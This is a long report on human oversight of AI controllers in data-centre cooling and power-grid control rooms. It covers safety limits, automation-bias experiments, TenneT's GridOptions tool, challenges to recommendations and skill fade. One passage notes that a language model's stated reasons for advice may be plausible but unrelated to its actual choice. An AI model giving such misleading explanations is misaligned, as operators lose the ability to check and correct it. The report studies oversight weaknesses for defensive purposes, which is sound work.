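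By August 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the change came from the operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The AI worked in five-minute cycles, which would mean up to 288 decisions a day to approve. A person could have reviewed any one of these in time, so workload, not speed, was the reason for dropping prior review.

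In each cycle, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effects of possible actions. The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The chosen action then went to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rule-based control at any time. The developers also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. Even so, its improvement over historical performance grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later.

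Google's account does not include how often any of these safeguards were triggered. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) has more information about the limits themselves, from a later project that adapted the method to a university campus and a commercial complex. For three months at each site, the AI and the building's conventional controller took turns, mostly on alternate days. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as the conventional controller.

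The researchers had to write down 59 limits on what the AI could do and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. The program could guarantee the first kind by never choosing a forbidden action. For the second kind it had to predict the consequences, and it allowed an action only if:

μ + α × σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction from several neural networks, σ is how much they disagree, α sets the degree of caution, and u is the limit. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 8 °C, and the networks predict 7.4 °C with a disagreement of 0.4. With α = 1, the program allows the action because 7.4 + 0.4 = 7.8. With α = 2, the total is 8.2 and the program rejects it. If all the networks make the same mistake, σ is small and the check offers little protection.

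Writing the limits was hard. Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they couldn't list all such situations beforehand, and had never needed to. Some limits conflicted, which sometimes left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that they ruled out actions the conventional controller was already taking. A few sensors reported in different units from the limits that applied to them. The team found these problems through months of work with the managers and engineers, on equipment where a mistake usually just made some rooms too warm. Their experience is the clearest evidence that approving limits in advance is difficult, skilled work, and a utility would have to do it for equipment where mistakes would do far more harm.

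Later results are promising but uneven. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) regards the two building trials as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The *Digital Twin-Based* study cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from a learned controller in a working data centre in 2025. But *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes such control as still at an early stage in production-scale data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. Newer designs build more of the protection into the controller itself. *From Data to Valves* (2026), for instance, describes a cooling-valve controller that learns on the device within a built-in safety envelope and has a proven limit on how far a single corrupt reading can influence its forecasts.

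Phaidra, a company founded in 2019 by former Google, DeepMind and Trane engineers, sells AI agents for running data centres. Phaidra claims on its product page that its *Liquid Cooling Agent* responds to sudden changes in computing load within seconds instead of minutes, and that it reduced temperature spikes from 5 or 6 °C to about 1 °C in tests in working data centres. An operator with no other duties could approve each adjustment in Google's five-minute cycles, but not at this speed.

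## How well human reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Many recommendations, such as a pumping schedule for tomorrow or a switching plan for next week, leave time for a check. Whether checking is worthwhile depends largely on the share of wrong recommendations reviewers catch and the share of good ones they reject. In experiments, people have missed from about a fifth to three quarters of wrong machine advice. Few of these experiments involved professional control room operators, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a utility can expect.

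### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reduce the risks of an AI system only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can avert the harm. A reject button may not be enough, because an operator who refuses to open circuit A in the earlier grid example needs another remedy, the authority to pay for it and the time to carry it out. Some advisers in Polish job centres lacked this power between 2014 and 2019, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor. They could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into groups, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so.

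Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. Operators know their networks well, but they often rely on the same data as the AI system, including any false breaker positions. In Italy's 2003 blackout, which did not involve AI, the Swiss operator knew that a line had failed but did not have at hand the time limit for reducing the load on the next one.

Exhaustion weakens self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow through. So does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Control room operators can face both on the same night shift. Even alert people need time to respond. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that it can take ten minutes to notice a crisis, understand it and act correctly.

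A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A conscientious operator may still have conflicting roles if the utility also judges them on the cost of redispatch. EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, some of whom received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals followed unfair advice as readily as fair advice, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

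All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). The conditions also affect blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On that view, a utility can't fairly blame an operator who lacked any of these three. Participants in *Don't blame me* (2026) seem to have felt this. Those who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to its crash, than those who had a meaningful choice.

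Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this varies with the setting. A utility can use their conditions to work out why its reviewers are failing, but it has to count the failures to find out how often they happen.

### Wrong advice that people accept

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, an operator follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out.

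Psychologists have studied errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, using AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, a diagnostic aid that does not use AI names a cause. Participants can usually check the diagnosis by clicking on two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one earlier study of this kind, and 75 percent did in another. Most of those who followed it had not looked at all the readings they needed to check it.

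Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no help or one of three aids. The simplest only diagnosed the fault, another also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the repair once the student agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared with all of them, even the one that only diagnosed the fault.

In a second experiment, participants made the same error for three different reasons. Some did not look at every relevant reading. Others saw a reading that contradicted the aid but discounted the reading, and others looked at it without taking it in. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked the advice.

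Experts miss errors in AI output too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors. They caught 29 percent when the rating was off by two points and 55 percent when it was off by four.

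Reviewers may not realise how much they are missing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks passed, they often missed these silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem or misread evidence that did reveal it. In a control room, a plan based on the wrong objective is a similar silent defect, since every line is within its limit and no alarm sounds.

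### Good advice that people reject

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) describes an experiment with 16 professional air traffic controllers that did not involve AI. The controllers rejected 23.8 percent of their own earlier solutions. They accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster when it matched their own strategy. Some rejections were therefore about style, so a utility that counts every override as a caught error will overestimate how well its reviewers catch wrong recommendations.

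The controllers may also have distrusted the supposed source. In the follow-up, Westin and colleagues told five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers viewed the human source more favourably. But the researchers lost part of one controller's data, which left complete data for only four people, too few to show how much the label matters.

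| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Errors missed | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AutoCAMS studies | Fault diagnoses (no AI) | 21% and 75% of participants | – |
| Physicians | AI-drafted messages | About 67–75% | – |
| Experts | AI ratings of teaching videos | 56% | 10% |
| Air traffic controllers | Their own solutions (no AI) | – | 23.8% |

Only the teaching experts have a figure in both columns, and a utility needs both figures. In the earlier water source example, a reviewer who rejects 23.8 percent of good advice has to catch about 32 percent of errors for the review to be worthwhile, a rate near the top of the physicians' range.

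Measures that help reviewers reject wrong recommendations can also make them reject more good ones. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes three randomised experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they accepted wrong advice less often but rejected good advice more often, whether the second opinion came from a peer or from another AI model. When they could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided the increase in rejected good advice.

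False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers perform like the teaching experts. They will object to 88 of the 200 wrong recommendations and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones, so about 11 of every 12 objections will be mistaken. An operator who learns this from experience, or from a manager who questions each override, may stop objecting.

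### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers at Politecnico di Torino and partner institutions ran the experiment that most closely resembles AI advice in a control room. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms and split 92 volunteers into four equal groups. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), the participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

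| Group | Alarms | Instructions for dealing with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen, plus AI recommendations |

The AI system combined reinforcement learning with a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how likely each cause is given the symptoms. After an hour of training, each participant dealt with three faults. The hardest began with a failed temperature controller, and the manual control for the cooling water also failed.

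A second paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describes what the researchers observed during the sessions. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following them. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen instructions. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI.

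Some participants turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the instructions. This is worrying for prior review, because they relied on the advice when they had the least time to check it. But the experiment tested whether support helps operators and did not measure how much wrong advice they would catch.

Other problems had little to do with AI. During the hardest fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. One participant trying to close a window on the screen pressed the emergency shutdown instead because both buttons were blue, a mistake a reviewer could make even after judging a recommendation correctly.

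### Whether people and AI do better together

Because individual experiments differ so much, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 studies. It compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores). The combination did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

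*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, automates the analysis and restricts it to generative AI. AI agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed that comparison, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work.

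These findings count against the idea that adding a person always improves a decision, but they concern average performance, so they do not show that prior review is useless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Someone reviewing a change of water source only needs to detect errors. If the reviewer makes a hundred ordinary decisions slightly worse but prevents one disaster, the review may be worth having, even though the average score would fall.

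As AI gets better at grid calculations, an operator who repeats them will probably add less, but one who knows that a crew is working beside circuit B has information the AI may lack. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work between person and AI was correlated with better results. This supports giving reviewers their own questions to answer, although other features of those experiments may explain the correlation.

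### Rare errors, heavy workloads and dull shifts

Reliable advice is harder to review than unreliable advice. *Automated decision aids* describes an experiment in which people mostly weighed an aid's suggestions against their own view when it was right 75 percent of the time, but tended to count its advice directly as evidence when it was right 95 percent of the time. Paying less attention to a reliable system is reasonable because it frees time for other work. But if nothing goes wrong for a long time, it can turn into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

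A more accurate system can leave fewer uncaught errors even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system is wrong 25 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors. Wrong recommendations that get through then make up 5 percent of the total. If a better system is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch only 40 percent of its errors, 3 percent get through. This improvement is much smaller than the fivefold drop in the system's error rate suggests, and the utility's reviewers get little practice at finding mistakes. If one recommendation in a thousand were wrong and an operator reviewed ten per shift, the operator would encounter an error about once in a hundred shifts.

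The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants could correct an AI system's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a control room, an operator may need only one click to accept a recommendation, but has to build and test another plan to replace it.

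In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to review an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

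*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, reports conflicting earlier findings on whether time pressure causes automation bias and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Too little work is also a problem, and the same operator may have too little and too much within an hour. Johnsen and Park point to boredom on quiet shifts and to overload when many alarms sound at once, as happened before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which did not involve AI.

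### Lost skills and the way back to manual control

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony of installing an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator can't follow every calculation and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task". The operator also keeps whatever work the designers could not automate, which is often the hardest part, while getting less practice at the rest.

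The AutoCAMS experiment provides some evidence of this. When the aids failed, students who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, participants whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it failed. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. Neither experiment followed people for years, as a study of fading skills would have to. Borst, Visser and colleagues write in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection* that the loss of skill in air traffic control is still mainly a fear, and they see training as the way to preserve expertise.

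If skills fade, adopting AI becomes harder to reverse. Suppose a tenth of a utility's operators leave each year, and their replacements train only with the AI system. After five years, about 41 percent of the operators will never have run the network without it, and after ten years about 65 percent. The others will be out of practice. The utility may also have put fewer people on each shift because the AI does part of the work.

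Switching off the AI would reverse the command in a second, but it would not bring back the operators' skills. If the system fails during a storm, operators may have only minutes to recover it, while retraining takes months. Each retirement looks harmless on its own, but adoption that was reversible in the first year may be practically irreversible by the tenth, without anyone having decided to make it so.

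This also affects everyday review. An operator who can't run the network manually has only formal causal power, because rejecting a recommendation requires finding an alternative. The utility could preserve its ability to return to manual operation by having every operator work without the AI at regular intervals and measuring whether they can still act within the recovery window. It would lose the AI's savings during those hours. A simple automatic controller could serve as the fallback for some tasks, but someone would still need the skill to maintain it and recognise when it was wrong.

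### Twelve mistaken assumptions

EDPS lists twelve assumptions organisations make about human oversight that are often wrong. Its examples mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as welfare or credit, but each assumption has a counterpart in the control room.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in a control room |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A flood produces readings unlike any in the training data |
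| It will hand over control in unusual cases | It does not recognise that the case is unusual |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The operator considers only the options on the screen |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The operator approves every proposal |
| Operators have the authority to decide | A manager questions every override |
| People and machines work better in combination | The operator rejects good advice and accepts bad advice |
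| Operators have suitable means to override the system | The time for a veto runs out before the operator has read the proposal |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A clear explanation makes a wrong recommendation convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | The utility cuts testing because "someone will check" |
| Operators know what to do | No procedure covers when to reject a recommendation |
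| Operators are able to do it | The operator is tired or out of practice |
| Operators have fitting intentions | The utility rewards low costs above all |

The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine-learning recommendations. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Explanations may make people more willing to follow advice, which would account for both findings. This helps when the advice is right, but the purpose of prior review is to catch wrong advice.

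Relying on human oversight to make up for defects in an AI system may be the most dangerous mistake a utility can make. If the supplier assumes that operators will catch the errors, and the operators assume that the supplier has tested the system, perhaps nobody will look for them.

### What can raise the catch rate

Defenders of human review reply that many of these experiments made success difficult by giving people little training, no experience of failures and badly designed screens. The AutoCAMS studies provide evidence for this view, as participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. Manzey and colleagues also found that failures had a stronger effect on behaviour than a run of correct advice. A utility could therefore include wrong recommendations in its simulator training, especially plausible ones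 that trigger no alarm.

Short delays can also help. In an experiment described in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. They relied on the AI less in cases where they shouldn't have relied on it, and their decisions were more accurate. Reviewers could also form their own view before they see the recommendation, which Sterz and colleagues suggest would keep it from anchoring their judgement. This would be practical for a utility deciding whether to change its water source, but hardly for every decision about a pump.

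Better screens and a lighter workload also help. In the simulated plant, participants whose alarms had no priorities took longer to respond than the other groups and searched for the critical alarm by trial and error. Interfaces that invite operators to challenge advice might help further. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting in advance which outputs a person reviews, to reduce reviewers' caseload. They are less sure about holding reviewers accountable for their decisions. Accountability may make people more attentive, but an operator who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful recommendation pass.

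These results make it plausible that a well-prepared operator would catch more errors than the physicians or the teaching experts did. They do not show how many more, or whether the gains would last through years of mostly correct advice.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Professional operators probably show less automation bias than the participants in many experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks that matched their work. Other studies did find bias under those conditions, but their evidence was much weaker.

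However, expertise does not fully protect reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were also susceptible.

Laboratory results may also be too optimistic. Participants know they are being studied, and researchers usually plant enough errors to count within an hour or two, whereas an operator on an ordinary shift may see no errors for months. Since people check less as a system proves reliable, a catch rate of 44 percent in an experiment could be lower in daily use. Operators' expertise would raise the rate and the rarity of real errors would lower it. Only tests on a utility's own operators, with errors about as rare as real ones, would show which effect is larger.

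There is even less evidence on whether reviewers do better when an error can't be undone. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was sending a professor an email, which can't be recalled. They rated this 4.65 out of 5 on average, and they trusted the agent least on that task.

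The study measured what students wanted, not how many errors they caught. The tasks also differed in more than reversibility, since an email is visible to an outsider. The researchers classed another task, checking which file to submit as a final assignment, as irreversible and higher in stakes, but students did not react to it the same way, perhaps because they could check the agent's answer themselves.

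None of these experiments gave reviewers the same wrong recommendation with and without a way to undo it. Reviewers might check more carefully when they know an action can't be undone, which would strengthen the case for concentrating review on irreversible actions. They might also become nervous and reject more good advice. A utility with a training simulator could test for both effects. To distinguish a catch rate of 44 percent from one of 60 percent, it would need about 150 independent judgements of wrong recommendations in each condition. It would also need a similar test with good recommendations to count false alarms.

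## How operators and the public can challenge a recommendation

An operator who suspects that a recommendation is wrong can't always say why, and may need to see the forecast behind it or a different plan before deciding. A challenge is a demand for these reasons or alternatives, and it can change the outcome. An override settles the matter, whereas a challenge may lead to an override, a better recommendation, or better reasons to accept the original one. An explanation alone doesn't let the operator challenge a recommendation, since the screen may show why circuit A should open and the circuit may then open whatever the operator thinks.

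A challenge is effective only if a person or software must respond to it and the decision can still be changed when the response arrives. Both conditions often hold for operators at the control desk, sometimes for a second engineer, and rarely for the people affected by the decision.

### GridOptions: a choice of plans

Operators can question a recommendation more easily when they have alternatives to compare it with. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch transmission company TenneT, gives them a set of plans for the next day instead of just one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room.

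The tool deals with congestion, when power flows reach or exceed what the lines can safely carry. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt grid with little spare capacity, where land is cheap and developers want to build solar parks. Congestion in the Netherlands has led to refused connections, postponed maintenance and higher redispatch costs. In Germany, it cost about €2.8 billion in 2024, according to *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025).

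A cheaper remedy is to rearrange the substations. Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins two bars. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically and pushes power onto other routes, much as opening circuit A does in the earlier grid example. GridOptions covers nine substations and allows at most three open couplers at a time. Operators check the next day's forecast flows every evening, including what would happen if any single element failed. The full design searches for remedies in five steps:

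1. The program calculates the flows for every permitted arrangement in every hour, using a simplified method.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits, favouring those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. It joins these into plans for the whole day. Line loading and switching both count as costs, and the program looks for the cheapest path from the first hour to the last. It repeats the search with many random weightings, so some plans favour low loading and others favour little switching.
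4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, which leaves 20 to 30.
5. It recalculates these with the full simulator that TenneT's operators already use.

The grouping matters because thirty near-copies of one plan would give an operator nothing to compare.

For each plan and hour, the screen shows the highest line loading, both with everything in service and after the worst single failure. It also shows how many substations have to change and how many couplers are open. Operators prefer to leave every coupler closed, so that plan is the default. In one published example, during many hours of the day, a failure would overload lines under the default plan. An alternative that switches two substations in the morning removes the overload in all but one hour. The operator can compare the lower loading with the extra switching and the remaining hour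 of overload on the same screen. The computer scientist Tim Miller named this approach evaluative AI in 2023. The software supplies evidence for and against several options, and the person judges them.

Somebody still has to choose which evidence to show. GridOptions does not yet include phase angle in its criteria. Its developers list it as a possible addition because it affects whether operators can close or open a coupler. An operator comparing plans can therefore see how much switching each plan needs, but not how easily anyone could undo that switching.

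### One proposal, or a ranked list

A single proposal gives the operator much less to work with. Someone who doubts it has to build an alternative from nothing.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstration assistant that searches for remedies when a power line is about to overload. Within three seconds, it shows the operator a ranked list of its best candidates. The operator can test each one in a load-flow simulation, which calculates the resulting power flows, before confirming it. This lets the operator check whether a remedy would work, but the ranking already reflects a judgement about what matters.

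Fuxjäger and colleagues made part of that judgement adjustable, with a setting from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (switching only). They tested it on about 250 simulated days with congestion. The program used 96 percent as much redispatch at 0.25 as at 0, and 3 percent as much at 0.75. It did thirty times as much switching at 0.75 as at 0.25. An operator who can change this setting can challenge the ranking as well as the items on it.

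### What TenneT has learned so far

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that, in calculations, fairly simple plans from GridOptions often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent compared with leaving the substations unchanged. They also found an improvement over the plans operators usually consider, but did not publish those figures. Neither result measures how often operators adopted a plan or what happened when they did.

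In the first working version, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans rather than the new set every day that the design called for. Daily sets would have taken too long to calculate and would have overwhelmed the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The tool recalculates every day how the listed plans would perform, and the developers suggested revising the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Knowing the plans well probably helps the operators criticize them, but they cannot ask for a plan that isn't on the list.

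Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool in the control room with all eight senior operators who used it. The operators worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question only near the end, and two needed help more often. Their trust in AI averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. The test showed that operators can use the screen, but it included no poor recommendations, so it didn't test whether they would catch a bad plan. Some operators skipped the drawing of the exact switching actions because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time, but an operator who does so would miss a wrong switch in the drawing.

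GridOptions does not yet let operators enter their own plans, so an operator with another idea has to test it in a separate system and compare the results by hand. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose letting operators enter plans in the tool and alerting them whenever it recommends something new to them.

### One challenge, from doubt to new ranking

People often doubt forecasts. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes a case at TenneT that involved no AI recommendation. The forecast had shown no congestion, but the loading on one part of the grid rose to 110 percent and then 120 percent. The operator simulated two ways of rerouting the power and found neither good enough. As a stopgap, the operator isolated part of the grid, which left it without protection against a further failure, and then arranged for two producers to lower their output. While waiting for them, the operator found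 that the cause was a plant producing 70 MW after declaring an output of zero.

Suppose the same mistake affects the earlier grid example. The forecast shows 1,000 MW travelling from the north to the city, and the software ranks opening circuit A first because it needs no redispatch. Before accepting, the operator notices that a plant connected at the substation is producing 70 MW for the city, although the forecast has it at zero. The operator enters the 70 MW and reruns the simulation.

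With circuit A open, the plant's power can reach the city by two routes. The southern line has a reactance of 1, and the route through circuit B and the direct line has a reactance of 2 + 3 = 5. The southern line therefore carries 5/6 of the 70 MW, or about 58 MW. Together with the 500 MW from the north, that makes 558 MW, which is 8 MW over the limit.

| Plan | Plant at 0 MW | Plant at 70 MW | If circuit B then fails |
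|---|---|---|---|
| Open circuit A | Works at no redispatch cost | Overloads the southern line | Direct line overloaded |
| Open circuit A and move 10 MW of output from the plant to the city | Not needed | Works for €600 an hour | Direct line overloaded |
| Keep both circuits and move output from the north to the city | Works for €5,000 an hour (83 MW) | Works for €10,600 an hour (177 MW) | All lines within limits |

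The challenge has eliminated the top-ranked plan, and a combination that nobody needed before now ranks first. It has also doubled the cost of the only plan that survives the loss of circuit B. An operator who expects a storm over that circuit now has to decide whether the extra safety is worth another €10,000 an hour. Calling the plant may cost less than either plan if the plant agrees to return to its declared output.

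Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose building this kind of exchange into GridOptions. An operator could keep the arrangement of one substation fixed and ask for new plans around it, or test the plans made for one weather forecast against another. So far they have a mock-up of the screens but no results from daily use.

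### What a rerun can miss

A rerun tests a recommendation only against what the simulator contains. Suppose the direct line's reactance is really 4.5 instead of 3, as in the earlier example of an outdated model. The €600 plan would then leave 652 MW on the southern line, but the simulator would still show 550 MW however many times the operator reran it.

A second, fuller calculation can catch some mistakes. Elia Group, which runs transmission grids in Belgium and part of Germany, has a tool that, like GridOptions, finds switching plans with the simplified method and then validates them with the full one. The full calculation can reveal voltage problems that the simplified one misses. But if both calculations use the same forecast and network data, an error in those inputs affects both results. To catch it, the operator needs evidence from outside the model, such as the measured flow on the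 southern line.

The reason a system gives may not be the real cause of its output. An optimiser usually selects its plan using the scores it displays, so those scores are fairly trustworthy as reasons. A language model that describes a neural network's choice produces its description separately, so the description can be plausible but unrelated to the choice. An operator can test a stated reason by changing the input it cites. If an assistant attributes its advice to strong wind, the operator can lower the wind forecast and rerun the assistant. If the advice stays the same, the wind did not determine it, at least not on its own.

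Each of these tests takes time. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) aims to produce plans for real European grids in under 15 minutes, and the GridOptions developers considered an hour acceptable for evening planning. Suppose the southern line can bear its overload for 15 minutes, switching takes one minute, and running the tool again and reading the result takes five. The operator then has time for two reruns before acting. Koster and colleagues suggest that operators could limit reruns during an incident to one region and less than five minutes. They also found that forecasts become more certain as time pressure rises, so operators have the most time to question a plan when the forecasts are least certain.

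If operators doubt a recommendation but can undo the action within the recovery window, they can carry it out, keep questioning it, and reverse it if the doubt proves justified. They must raise any challenge to an irreversible action before taking it, and the utility should decide in advance what happens if time runs out before the challenge is resolved. A reasonable rule would be that an unresolved doubt blocks an irreversible action unless waiting is more dangerous than acting.

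### Authority to refuse, and blame for refusing

TenneT's operators make the final decision on switching, but their other options depend on the state of the grid. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* reports that in an alert, operators can ask producers to reduce output and can offer compensation to those who refuse. They can instruct a producer without its consent only in an emergency or a blackout. So an operator who is free to reject a switching plan may still need producers' consent to use redispatch instead.

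Fear of blame can also weaken an operator's authority. After a blackout, an operator who followed the software can point to its recommendation, but one who refused it is on record as having gone against the advice. Suppose an operator wants only to avoid blame, and expects four times as much for a wrong refusal as for a wrong acceptance. This operator will refuse only when more than 80 percent sure that the advice is wrong, because at 80 percent the expected blame is the same either way (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). Most people would want a reviewer to object to a change in a city's water source at a far lower level of doubt.

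Operators sometimes have to disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid, and they may hesitate if they expect to be punished for it. After the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which did not involve AI, the official investigators recommended that operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. A utility could similarly protect anyone who refuses an AI recommendation in good faith and gives a short reason, whatever happens afterwards. The protection need not cover an operator who rejects a recommendation without reading it.

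### A second engineer

Operators can compare the plans they are given, but they can't easily tell which good plans are missing. A second engineer who uses a different method has a better chance of spotting those.

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) examines one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With every coupler closed, a single failure could have pushed a line to 144 percent of its limit. The researchers first used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters a population of plans. In runs of up to 30 minutes, it found no plan that kept every line below 100 percent after a failure. An exact method found several such plans in less than three minutes, although a computer first had to calculate the flows for every grid arrangement. Some of these plans needed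 only one change of arrangement during the day.

The study covered a single day, used the simplified calculation and treated the forecast as certain, and its evolutionary search was not the one in GridOptions. Even so, the result is a good reason to be wary of any list of plans that looks complete, because an operator who saw only the evolutionary search's list might have paid for unnecessary redispatch.

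A second engineer can also check whether a plan still works if the forecast is wrong. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast and then tested them under four others. They raised or lowered all wind power by 10 percent, or raised it by 25 percent in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25 percent in the other. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made the overload much worse than doing nothing would have. These actions deserve a challenge, and an engineer would not have found them from the ranking for the original forecast.

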